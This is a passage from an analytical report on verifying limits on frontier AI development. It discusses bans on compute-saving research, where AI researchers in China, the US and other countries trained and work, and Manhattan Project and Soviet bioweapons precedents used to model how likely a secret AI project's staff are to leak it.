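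### Restricting research to hold the threshold

Governments could respond to falling compute requirements by lowering the limits. If requirements fell threefold each year, the largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years. Soon afterwards, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable. They would instead restrict the research that lowers compute requirements. Barnett, a co-author of their draft, argues that governments would need a restriction of this kind to hold AI back for more than a few months.

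The draft covers research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered clusters, and better AI chips. States could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited work. A technical body would decide which research to prohibit and which only to monitor, and developers training above 10²² FLOP could use only methods on an approved list. An unfamiliar technique in the training code would then be evidence of forbidden research. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps as much as steady progress, because the Transformer alone cut compute needs about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

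Scher and colleagues cite precedents for keeping science secret. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 treated information about nuclear weapons as restricted from the moment anyone produced it, even privately. Courts have never fully tested that rule against the right to free speech, because the government dropped its 1979 case against a publication that planned to reveal how the hydrogen bomb works. American export law classed cryptography as a munition until 1996. At Asilomar in 1975, biologists voluntarily agreed not to do certain DNA experiments. AI is a harder case because, as Scher and colleagues admit, the relevant know-how is already spread across private companies.

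Restricting research would considerably harm science. Scher and colleagues call it "normally a bad idea" and accept that the ban might have to be somewhat broad within AI. Their expectation of little damage outside AI seems optimistic. They exempt applications such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery, but those fields also use general methods, and a medical team that found a much cheaper way to train its models might have to report the discovery instead of publishing it. Some factories that make AI chips also make smartphone chips, so limits on manufacturing research would affect consumer electronics. Doctoral supervisors would have to check whether a thesis was legal. Everyone would also give up cheaper and less energy-hungry AI, because the methods that let a small group cross a threshold also lower the bills of users such as hospitals.

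Even an imperfectly enforced ban could cause a long delay. If it slowed the annual fall in compute requirements from threefold to 1.5-fold, the wait until 10²² FLOP was enough would rise from 5.2 years to 14. But a ban can't undo progress made before it starts, and Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. He also expects problems from researchers who move to uncooperative states, classified programmes that governments won't open to inspectors, and AI systems that do the research themselves. A covert programme could also keep its discoveries secret, so the ban would slow the spread of methods to small groups more reliably than it would slow a determined state.

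## Could a country staff a secret frontier programme from its own talent?

Inspectors would find it harder to notice a project that a state could staff entirely at home. A researcher who moves abroad to join an AI project usually leaves records in two countries, such as a resignation in one and a visa in the other, and former colleagues may have heard about the job offer. When a graduate goes from a university in Beijing to an institute in Beijing, only Chinese institutions hold the records. Judging by the small companies that came close to the frontier, such a project would need roughly 70 to 170 technical staff to get that close, and 100 to 500 to go further.

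### Where top researchers train and work

The best long-run data on AI talent covers researchers who publish at NeurIPS, an annual conference that accepts about a quarter of submissions. MacroPolo (2020), a think tank that has since closed, traced 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 conference. It used the country of a person's first degree as a rough guide to where they came from, and found that 53 per cent worked in a different country. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (MacroPolo, 2023) put that share at 42 per cent for 2022. In March 2026 The Economist applied the same method to 600 randomly chosen papers, with almost 4,000 authors, from the 2025 conference.

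| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took first degree in China | 29% | 47% | 50% |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Work in China | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree, still in China | About a third | 58% | 68% |

Chinese institutions now depend very little on foreigners. If half of the conference's authors took their first degree in China and 68 per cent of those work there, then 34 per cent of all authors both took their first degree and work in China. Authors working in China make up 37 per cent of the total, so about nine in ten of them took their first degree there. At American institutions, about 35 per cent of authors took their first degree in the United States.

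The conference figures probably overstate China's lead in people who could train a frontier model. The Economist points out that Chinese scientists often need conference papers to win promotion, while many of the best American researchers work for companies that publish little. Almost half of China's AI researchers are students, compared with about 30 per cent in the West. Many authors work on topics unrelated to large language models. The figures better indicate how many promising recruits a country has than how many people could start work on a large training run immediately.

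Broader counts of researchers seem to contradict one another. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts more AI talent in the United States than in any other country. Yet The Economist, citing the data firm Digital Science, reports that China has more active AI researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined. Coverage probably explains the difference. According to ThePrint (2026), the Stanford report takes its count of AI authors and inventors from Zeki, a firm that doesn't track researchers in China.

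### The people behind DeepSeek

DeepSeek offers a more direct test than conference data, because its staff have trained near-frontier models and are named in its papers. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked up the 223 people credited on the company's first five papers in OpenAlex, a public research catalogue that records authors' institutions over time. They found profiles for 211 people and career histories for 201. In an update published by the Hoover Institution (2026), they added the papers on DeepSeek-V3.2 and V4.

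| | April 2025 study | June 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at an American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

Of the 49 people in the first study with American ties, 31 had spent only one year in the United States and nine had spent five years or more. Only three of those nine still had an American affiliation. In the update, 70 per cent of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and those who had spent longer in the United States were no more likely to stay.

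Some of these histories probably belong to other people with the same names. The first study's list of American institutions includes Pfizer, Amgen, an electric power institute and several hospitals, and it gives one DeepSeek author a current post at Boston Children's Hospital. The catalogue's records also probably changed between 2025 and 2026. In 2025, 14 of the 28 people with known histories among the 31 credited on all of DeepSeek's papers had no recorded foreign affiliation. In 2026, only ten of the 31 had none. These must be the same people, and they were still writing papers for DeepSeek, so they are unlikely to have gained that many foreign posts in the meantime.

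The true share of DeepSeek's staff who never left China could be somewhat higher or lower than 54 per cent. False matches with scientists abroad make the staff look more international than they are, but a catalogue of publications can miss a foreign internship or degree that produced no paper.

Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* (2026) describes DeepSeek's team as entirely educated in China, but the Hoover Institution's figures do not support this. The Economist claims only that none of the core contributors to R1 held a foreign degree. That could be true even though Zegart and Johnston's records suggest that some had spent a year at an American university.

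Zegart and Johnston also dispute the idea that DeepSeek succeeded with novices. The median author had 249 citations. Among the 31 regular contributors the median was 501, compared with 338 for the people credited on OpenAI's o1. Citations are a weak measure of skill at training models, and the later jump to 681 partly comes from other researchers citing DeepSeek's own papers. Still, the regular contributors were established researchers by early 2025, so another Chinese institute might not be able to repeat their work with fresh graduates.

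China could very probably staff a frontier project without hiring anyone from abroad. The 145 people with purely Chinese careers would be enough for a near-frontier team by headcount, although some of them label data or handle business and compliance. They also worked beside colleagues with experience abroad, but the colleagues who had studied in America and come home would not need a visa to join a Chinese state project. For verification, where experienced people live now matters more than where they studied, and 171 of the 201 authors in the first study were at Chinese institutions in 2025.

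### America's reliance on foreign researchers

The United States has more experience of frontier training than any other country, but it relies heavily on people who grew up elsewhere. Among NeurIPS authors at American institutions in 2019, 31 per cent had American first degrees and 27 per cent had Chinese ones. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* puts the Chinese share at 38 per cent in 2022. By 2025, according to The Economist, each group made up about 35 per cent. Authors with American first degrees at American institutions therefore made up about 11 per cent of all NeurIPS authors that year, a third of the share with Chinese first degrees at Chinese institutions.

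Company data gives mixed evidence on how many frontier AI researchers come from China. According to a leaked staff list, half the researchers at the "superintelligence" lab Meta set up in 2025 came from China. The Economist found that 15 per cent of 483 contributors to GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, but its list included marketing and design staff, who are probably less likely than the researchers to have studied in China.

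An American project could still find enough people at home. If 35 per cent of the 470 people Scher and colleagues counted on GPT-5 had American first degrees, OpenAI alone could supply about 165. The government could also use foreign-born researchers who have become citizens. But excluding everyone else would deprive the project of many experienced people, and Chinese nationals still at the companies would see which colleagues had gone. A secret American programme would therefore probably have more foreigners in a position to notice it than a Chinese one would.

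Most Chinese researchers who were already in the United States have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed up the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were in other countries. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) finds a higher rate of departure, but it covers science and engineering graduates from all countries, including people who took American doctorates as far back as 1980.

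New arrivals have fallen much faster. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped 89 per cent since 2017, with an 80 per cent drop in the last year. This implies that arrivals were still at about 55 per cent of their 2017 level a year earlier. Delays in recording recent moves may explain some of the sudden fall, and Fortune (2026) notes that more researchers still enter the country than leave it. But if the fall continues, the United States will have to train more of its own researchers, and fewer people with close ties to China will work in its laboratories.

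### Countries with smaller pools

The Economist's ranking of countries by top AI researchers drops steeply after China, with 2,152, and the United States, with 1,810. South Korea is third, with 244. The counts add up to about 5,760, which is more than the number of authors on the 600 papers it sampled, so they are safer as proportions than as national totals. The table gives the counts for six countries that might want a frontier programme, with one of the strongest models that people there have trained.

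| Country | Top researchers counted | Leading model | Where key people gained experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 244 | K-EXAONE (LG) | Mostly Korea, but LG's chief AI scientist came from Google and the University of Michigan |
| United Kingdom | 230 | Gemini (Google), built partly in London | Many countries, within an American company |
| France | 103 | Mistral Large 3 (Mistral AI) | The Paris laboratories of Meta and Google |
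| India | 28 | Sarvam-105B (Sarvam AI) | India, with some training in Europe |
| United Arab Emirates | 28 | K2-V2 (LLM360) | Largely abroad |
| Russia | 10 | GigaChat (Sberbank) | Mostly Russia |

France and Britain have people who could lead a frontier run, but most of them gained their experience at American-owned companies. Mistral's founders are French and learned to train large models at Meta and Google without leaving Paris. A French state project could recruit people like them without needing visas, but their former employers would know who had left. Britain has more top researchers than France, and much of Google DeepMind's staff works there, but no British-owned company has a model near the frontier. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that Britain has long relied on international talent. A secret British project would probably have to recruit people from an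 American company, some of them foreign citizens.

Of the six countries, South Korea has the strongest case for a home-trained team. It has large technology companies that train their own models, and LG's work shows that a mainly Korean staff can build a capable one. But no developer there has yet come as close to the frontier as DeepSeek. A state project could probably find 70 competent engineers, but it might struggle to find several people who had directed a training run of that quality.

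The number of top researchers in India depends greatly on who counts them. Zeki lists 50,460 AI authors and inventors in India, second only to the United States among the countries it covers, while The Economist finds as few top researchers as in the Emirates. Many of the best Indian graduates leave. In 2019 nearly all the Indian-trained authors at NeurIPS had gone abroad, and by 2022 one-fifth had stayed. Stanford's data also shows a large net outflow of AI talent from India between 2010 and 2025, though it shrank near the end. If India wanted a frontier team quickly, it would probably try to bring home people from American companies, which would see them resign.

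The Emirates would depend most on foreigners. K2-V2, a model from a university in Abu Dhabi, almost matched an Alibaba model half its size in mathematics, so researchers working for an Emirati institution can train a respectable model. But the university recruited its president from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and part of its model-building team works in California. A project that hires this way leaves a long trail of people in other countries.

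Russia's count of ten probably understates its talent. Few Russian scientists have had much reason or opportunity to attend Western conferences since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Sberbank and Yandex have both trained large models with mostly Russian staff. But many technical workers left after the invasion. Russia may have enough people for a small team, but outsiders know less about them than about researchers in the other five countries, because fewer publish in the places that talent trackers search.

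A country's population is a poor guide to whether it has the talent for a frontier programme. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers per head, according to Stanford HAI, and The Economist's counts put both above France. The Swiss Apertus model suggests that a small country with good universities can find enough engineers for a large training run and still lack people who know how to make the resulting model competitive.

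### People or chips?

A country without a frontier model may be short of people, short of chips, or unwilling to pay. Clancy and Naugle treat skilled staff and computing hardware as separate limits in their model of AI competition. Growth continues until a country runs out of one input, after which more of the other does little good. They also stress that some inputs take longer to supply than others. A government can buy chips in months if someone will sell them, but training a workforce takes years, and recruiting foreigners is the usual way to shorten the wait.

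Money for chips is a minor obstacle to building a model at DeepSeek-V3's level. A cluster of 2,048 H100s, enough for V3's final training run, would cost roughly $64 million at 2025 prices. All six governments could afford that, although Russia could not legally buy the chips from Nvidia. The estimate excludes earlier experiments, which usually cost more than the final run. If Britain or South Korea made a serious effort and failed to match V3, a lack of experienced people would be a more likely reason than a lack of money for chips.

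Near the frontier, compute becomes a tighter limit than talent. The clusters that Luan expects future research to need would strain most national budgets. China has plenty of researchers but much less access to advanced chips than the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang call America's advantage in chips "major". Fortune reports that private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in the United States in 2025, compared with $12.4 billion in China, though Chinese state funding narrows that gap by an unknown amount. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) reports that V4 still trails American models on benchmarks, and a lack of compute explains that better than a lack of researchers does.

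| Country | Main shortage for a model near the frontier |
|---|---|
| China | Chips |
| United States | Neither, unless it excludes foreign-born staff |
| South Korea, United Kingdom, France | Compute on the largest scale, and leaders not employed by American companies |
| India | Compute, and experienced people who have moved abroad |
| United Arab Emirates | People |
| Russia | Both |

The evidence for these judgements is thin, but if they are right, tracking recruitment would be most useful against the Emirates or a similar state with money and few experts. Against China, inspectors would learn more from tracking chips, because a Chinese project could hire everyone it needed inside the country but would still have to find the hardware.

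Shortages of people and chips also affect each other, since researchers want to work where they can run large experiments. In Schneider and Hauser's 2024 podcast, Fanelli argued that a company with plenty of chips can ask the best people why they work anywhere else. Schneider wondered whether a lack of good Chinese chips by 2025 or 2026 would persuade engineers to stay in America. It has evidently not stopped them from going home, since the share of Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees who had returned to China rose from 12 per cent in 2019 to 28 per cent in 2025.

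### What travel limits and returning researchers change

Returning researchers make a Chinese project easier to observe at first, because their foreign colleagues know their abilities and their move is public. Yang Zhilin, for example, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and returned to found Moonshot AI in 2023. Of the ten people in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who went back to China, two founded companies, two took senior jobs at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. All nine are prominent enough that a sudden disappearance would attract attention. China's Qiming Plan recruits such people with salaries above 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. Its offers also reach many people who turn them down and can talk about them.

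This advantage fades as more people train at home. Three-fifths of Chinese graduates in The Economist's sample continued their studies in China. Foreign professors have never supervised these people, and foreign companies have never interviewed them. In ten years a Chinese laboratory might have leaders whom almost nobody abroad has worked with, so foreign intelligence services would have fewer old friends and colleagues to ask about them.

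Limits on travel would speed up this loss of contact. In early 2025 American news outlets reported that Chinese officials had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. The reports relied on unnamed sources, so it is unclear how many people the limits covered. Widespread limits would make it harder for researchers to talk to foreign colleagues, defect or attend an interview abroad. They would also make absences less informative, because a researcher who misses a conference does not stand out if the whole company has stopped travelling.

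American policy has also reduced contact. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long visa delays, indictments that collapsed, and customs officers who searched Chinese researchers' devices. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 per cent felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to Chinese institutions. These measures may have stopped some transfer of knowledge to China, but they have also left fewer Chinese scientists with American friends and made those who do have them more cautious about talking to them.

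Public data can replace some personal contact. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) reconstructs moves between employers in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia, then compares the destinations of AI staff with those of other workers leaving the same sectors. If 5 per cent of non-AI staff leaving technology firms went to government institutes, for instance, inspectors should expect about five such moves among 100 departing AI specialists, and 20 would be worth investigating. The study has no equivalent map for China. Inspectors could instead follow Chinese scientists through their publications, as *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* did with graduates of American universities, but only while they keep publishing.

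Travel limits would hamper interviews most. Scher and Thiergart want inspectors to meet researchers in neutral places, which is impossible if a government won't let the researchers leave. A treaty that relied on interviews would need to guarantee that the people on its register could travel to them, so China and the United States would both have to relax rules they adopted for other reasons.

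## Would a secret AI project leave as large a human trail as the Manhattan Project or the Soviet bioweapons programme?

A secret AI project would probably leave a smaller human trail, because it would need only a few hundred people, or a few thousand if the state also had to build a large data centre for it. The Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs, employed about 129,000 people at its peak, and the Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands. Yet both programmes hid their scale from important rivals for years, so even a huge workforce did not guarantee early discovery.

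### The workforce behind the bomb

The Manhattan Project's contractors had 125,310 employees in June 1944, according to a once-secret personnel report cited in Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* puts the peak at nearly 129,000. That count includes military personnel, which probably explains the difference.

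Many more people passed through the Manhattan Project than worked on it at any one time. At Hanford in Washington state, where reactors made plutonium, 20 per cent of construction workers left in an average month. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where plants enriched uranium, 17 per cent of construction workers and 6.6 per cent of operators left each month on average. Contractors made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, and Wellerstein estimates that 485,000 of them came before the war ended. That was roughly one American in 250, although some people may have been hired more than once. The US National Park Service puts the total at "more than 500,000" in *Leaders of the Manhattan Project* and "well over 600,000" in *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project*.

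Most Manhattan Project workers built or ran factories. Construction peaked in early 1944, after which operators at Oak Ridge were the largest group. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, barely shows on Wellerstein's graph, with a couple of thousand people at most. It had only part of the research staff, since scientists also worked at universities such as Chicago and Berkeley.

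According to the Nuclear Museum's *Spotlight*, only officials and top scientists understood the purpose of the Manhattan Project. When Bill Wilcox, who went on to work at Oak Ridge, asked at his interview what he would be doing, the interviewer told him only that it was secret.

### Who found out about the bomb

Secrecy on the Manhattan Project broke down often, but usually without much harm. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* reports that the project's official history counts more than 1,500 leaks of classified information. Most seem to have been careless talk. Security officers also handled about 100 cases of suspected espionage and 200 of suspected sabotage. In 1943 they investigated several Protestant ministers in the South who had preached about the devastating energy in uranium-235, and traced the idea to a harmless pamphlet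 from a Bible college in Chicago.

These figures give a rough rate of careless talk. If the project had 100,000 staff on average over the two years from September 1943, when this count began, about one person in 130 caused an investigation each year. At the same rate, a team of 500 would cause about four investigations a year. The great majority of leaks in the 1940s reached people who could not interpret them or had no reason to pass them on, and the same would probably be true of leaks from a secret AI project.

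The Soviet Union did find out about the Manhattan Project. Its agents in London had learned of British research on the bomb in 1941, and in April 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, which he took as a sign of secret work. Soviet intelligence later had several sources inside the American project. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, both physicists at Los Alamos, separately handed over the design of the plutonium bomb. Hall approached the Soviets himself, at 19. American and British investigators did not identify Fuchs until 1949, when they matched decrypted Soviet cables to his movements.

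Germany had at least as much reason as the Soviet Union to look for the Manhattan Project, but it never grasped the project's scale. Some German physicists interned in England at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima. The Soviet Union was able to follow the trail left by the project's workforce because it had sympathisers among the scientists. Germany had driven many of those scientists out of Europe.

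Flyorov's method would work less well on AI researchers. Leading American companies already publish little, so a researcher who stopped publishing would stand out only if they had been doing so regularly, as many Chinese researchers do.

### Seventeen years of Soviet secrecy

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. At about the same time, Soviet leaders decided to use genetic engineering to create more dangerous germs, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). They hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as an ordinary pharmaceutical business.

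Estimates of the Soviet bioweapons programme's staff vary by up to a factor of two. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, put the total at about 70,000. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, divides this into 40,000 at Biopreparat (including 9,000 scientists and engineers), 15,000 at the Defence Ministry and 10,000 at the Agriculture Ministry. A Federation of American Scientists profile gives 25,000 to 32,000, plus about 10,000 in Defence Ministry laboratories. It also says that Biopreparat's staff divided their effort about evenly between weapons and medicines, so some of Alibek's 70,000 may have had little to do with weapons.

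An accident in 1979 gave outsiders evidence of the programme. Anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, but some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and the dispute lasted more than a decade.

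Much better evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain while on a trip to France. *Bioweapons from Russia* credits his defection and Alibek's with revealing the programme's full scale, about 17 years after it began. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. Work still continued at least into the 1990s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

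Soviet managers limited what any one defector could reveal. Zilinskas writes that even senior Biopreparat staff lacked the clearance to know about top-level decisions. They learned some of what they knew from military scientists, who talked while they worked together or relaxed. Other lapses stayed within the system. Igor Domaradskij, a former institute director, describes in his memoir a scientist who stole a sample of an antibiotic-resistant germ from the Sverdlovsk laboratory in 1984 to use for his doctorate. Tests matched the sample to the laboratory, and senior officials reportedly covered up the theft.

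An earlier Soviet bioweapons programme, begun in the 1920s, shows how much depends on access to witnesses. Western intelligence services knew very little about it, and nobody abroad could question the people involved, until Germany invaded in 1941 and captured hundreds of thousands of soldiers, some of whom had worked at military laboratories. Two German officers collected their accounts, which American forces obtained when they captured the officers in 1945. Much of the information was useful, though some was wrong.

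### Comparing like with like

Comparing 129,000 people with 500 AI researchers exaggerates the difference, because the first group is a whole industrial workforce and the second is a design team. The next table lists the different jobs separately. Its figures for AI research are the earlier estimates of 70 to 170 technical staff to come near the frontier and 100 to 500 to advance it. The other AI figures are rough guesses.

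| Work | Manhattan Project | Soviet bioweapons | Secret AI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and design | A couple of thousand at Los Alamos, plus university staff | 9,000 scientists and engineers at Biopreparat alone | 70 to 500 |
| Building the sites | Tens of thousands | – | 100 to 200 to convert a building for 2,000 chips; 1,000 or more to build a site for 100,000 |
| Running the sites | Tens of thousands, mostly at Oak Ridge | Tens of thousands | About 50 for 2,000 chips; several hundred for 100,000 |

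The guess of 50 people to run a small site assumes ten posts for technicians, electricians and guards, each needing about five people to cover it around the clock, allowing for holidays. A cluster of 2,048 H100s, enough for DeepSeek-V3's final run, uses about 3 megawatts including cooling. That is as much as a few thousand homes use, and an existing industrial building might already have the supply. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 150 megawatts and probably a new site.

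The gap is smallest among researchers. Los Alamos had perhaps four times as many people as the largest AI team in the table, while Oak Ridge and Hanford had at least 50 times as many builders and operators as a large hidden data centre would need. The Manhattan Project needed so many builders and operators because nobody had produced uranium-235 or plutonium in quantity before. The nearest equivalent in AI is making the chips, which commercial factories already do for thousands of customers. A state could divert finished chips without employing anyone to make them.

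### Who would know it was a violation?

Builders, suppliers and other outsiders would see parts of a secret project, but they would be useful witnesses only if they realised that something was wrong.

| Group | What they would see | Would they know that it broke the treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| Lead researchers and responsible officials | The size and purpose of the run | Yes |
| Other researchers and engineers | Their own part, and usually the number of chips | Most could work it out |
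| Technicians and guards | Thousands of AI chips running day and night | Only if they knew the site was undeclared |
| Finance and procurement staff | False company names or hidden budgets | They would know that someone was hiding something, but perhaps not what |
| Builders and electricity company staff | A building with heavy power and cooling | Rarely |
| Chip suppliers | The size of an order and the name of the buyer | Rarely, if the buyer was a front company |

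Support staff on a secret AI project would in some ways be better placed than the workers at Oak Ridge to recognise what they were working on. Hardly anyone in 1943 had heard of an atomic bomb, but a technician today knows what a room full of AI chips is for. If an agreement were in force, its main limits would have been in the news. However, an AI project could look more ordinary than Hanford, where builders could see that the project was extraordinary. Companies build data centres everywhere, and many already guard them closely and keep their customers' names private, so an electrician fitting out a secret one might think it was just another job.

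If the project instead used part of a declared data centre, even the technicians would have no reason to be suspicious, because the building and its chips would be legal.

### A simple leak model

Over *t* years, the earlier one-year formula for a team's chance of a leak becomes roughly *P* = 1 − exp(−*p* × *n* × *t*), where *p* is still the chance that a given person exposes the project in a year and *n* the number of people. This assumes that *p* stays constant. Baker and colleagues write that the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes depends on the "number and loyalty of accomplices", which correspond to *n* and *p*.

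The best-known estimate of *p* is about 4 in a million. Grimes (2016) calculated it in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* to test conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings. He used three exposed secrets: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated, and unreliable forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that by the time each secret came out, the chance of exposure had reached at least half. PRISM lasted about six years in an agency of 30,000 people, so *p* was at least about ln 2 ÷ (30,000 × 6), or 4 in a million. The Tuskegee study gave almost the same figure. The FBI case gave 245 in a million, because the laboratory had only 500 staff.

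If each person has a 4.09 in a million chance of exposing a secret project in a given year, the chance of exposure that year is 41 per cent for a project of 129,000 people and 0.2 per cent for one of 500. For the 500-person project to have a 50 per cent chance of exposure in a year, each person's chance would have to be about 1 in 700, some 340 times higher.

Grimes's own formula gives a 34 per cent chance of exposure in one year for 129,000 people because he first works out the chance of at least one leak in a year and then treats that as the yearly rate of exposure. His formula can therefore never give more than 63 per cent for one year, however many people know the secret. The extra step makes little difference for a team of 500.

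Readers also found a worse mistake within days of publication. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that when the number of conspirators fell over time, Grimes's graphs showed a falling probability that the secret had already come out, which is impossible. Grimes fixed the equations in *Correction* (2016). The results for a constant number of conspirators did not change, so the figures above still hold.

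The three cases are a bigger problem than the mathematics. Another reader in the same discussion noted that one of the three values of *p* was more than 50 times the other two, which leaves little basis for a general estimate. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) reused the same low value, so it does not add independent evidence.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, also argues that Grimes's *p* may be too high because he used only secrets that came out, and nobody can count those that never did. But Grimes also counted everyone at each institution, when far fewer knew the secret, which makes *p* too low. If only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 staff knew about PRISM, *p* would be 100 times higher, at about 1 in 2,600, and a team of 500 would have a 17 per cent chance of exposure each year.

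Hagen also reports the philosopher M Dentith's argument that none of the people who exposed these secrets was a conspirator. They were officials, analysts or contractors who worked nearby and objected to what they found. Colleagues at the same company or institute could therefore expose a secret AI project, as could members of its own team.

Finally, a secret may need to last only until the project succeeds. The Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Germany and Japan for the three years or so that it needed. A secret AI project might need only a year or two, so leaks that would eventually expose it might come too late.

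### Testing the model on the two programmes

Even Grimes's low value of *p* suggests that both programmes were likely to be exposed. If the Manhattan Project's workforce averaged half its peak over three years, its chance of exposure was about 55 per cent. It was exposed, but only to the Soviet Union. For the Soviet programme, the formula gives at least a 90 per cent chance of exposure within 17 years, whether the programme had 35,000 or 70,000 staff. It also gives an even chance of exposure within five years, but the programme lasted more than 15 years before Pasechnik defected.

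The formula probably fits badly because it treats everyone alike, when most of the staff could not have exposed either programme. An estimate of *p* is more useful if it covers only those who understood the work. At least four Soviet sources worked at Los Alamos (Fuchs, Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer). If the laboratory had 2,000 staff for two years, that is one spy for every 1,000 person-years of work. Wellerstein's graph leaves out soldiers, and if they doubled the staff, the rate was about 1 in 2,000. The Soviet bioweapons programme had one major defection among 9,000 scientists and engineers over 17 years, or about 1 in 150,000 person-years. A single defection is very weak evidence for a rate, and Biopreparat took years to grow to that size, so the true rate could easily have been several times higher.

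| Basis for *p* | Yearly chance per person | Exposure of 170 people in one year | Exposure of 500 people in one year | Exposure of 500 people in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grimes, lowest value | 1 in 240,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Soviet bioweapons scientists | 1 in 150,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% |
| Grimes, FBI case | 1 in 4,100 | 4% | 12% | 46% |
| Soviet sources at Los Alamos | 1 in 2,000 | 8% | 22% | 71% |
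| Value needed for an even yearly chance | 1 in 720 | 21% | 50% | 97% |

A secret AI project of 500 people would have a 2 per cent chance of exposure in five years if it resembled the Soviet bioweapons programme, and a 71 per cent chance if it resembled the Manhattan Project. The number of staff matters less than how likely they are to talk. The Soviet Union watched its scientists closely, restricted their travel and punished disloyalty severely. The United States recruited quickly in wartime, and some of its best scientists were communists at a time when the Soviet Union was an ally.

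A secret AI project in an authoritarian state would probably be closer to the Soviet case, and one in a democracy closer to Los Alamos. But an American AI project might have nobody like Hall, because few American researchers are likely to feel as loyal to China as he did to the Soviet Union. Some might instead talk because they feared what the AI system could do. If AI systems took over much of the research, there would be fewer possible witnesses.

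### Vetting and rewards

Officials can check a few hundred people far more carefully than half a million. In 1942 the FBI was receiving 110,000 requests a month to check names for the military. Investigators rejected many applicants for Oak Ridge and Hanford, but they could not interview the friends and former employers of every construction worker. Officials could do this for a team of 170 and keep watching them for years. After Edward Snowden revealed PRISM in 2013, the National Security Agency began to require two authorised people to approve sensitive tasks and monitored staff for unusual behaviour, according to AI Frontiers.

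Careful vetting takes time, however, and leaves fewer people to choose from. A standard American security check can take months or years. According to AI Frontiers, investigators probably could not complete checks on many of the people an American project would want, given how many come from China. Isolation would put others off. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told the magazine that leading engineers would join a start-up before they would move to rural North Dakota. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study of how to protect AI models, answered that only the small groups working directly on the most advanced models would need the strictest conditions.

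The shortage of experienced researchers could force a secret project to accept people it did not fully trust. Fuchs had been a communist activist in Germany, but the British needed physicists and let him join their bomb research, which later took him to Los Alamos. If only a few hundred people in the world can lead a frontier training run, a state that wanted to recruit one of them might overlook a similar risk. A state that trained its own graduates could be more selective.

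Rewards for reporting would have the opposite effect. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* explains that the philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members can gain a lot by exposing it, with little to lose. The Soviet programme was hard to defect from because a scientist would have had to get abroad and might have left family behind. A treaty could offer money, a new home and safety for relatives. If this raised *p* from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 700, a team of 500's annual chance of exposure would rise from 22 to 50 per cent.

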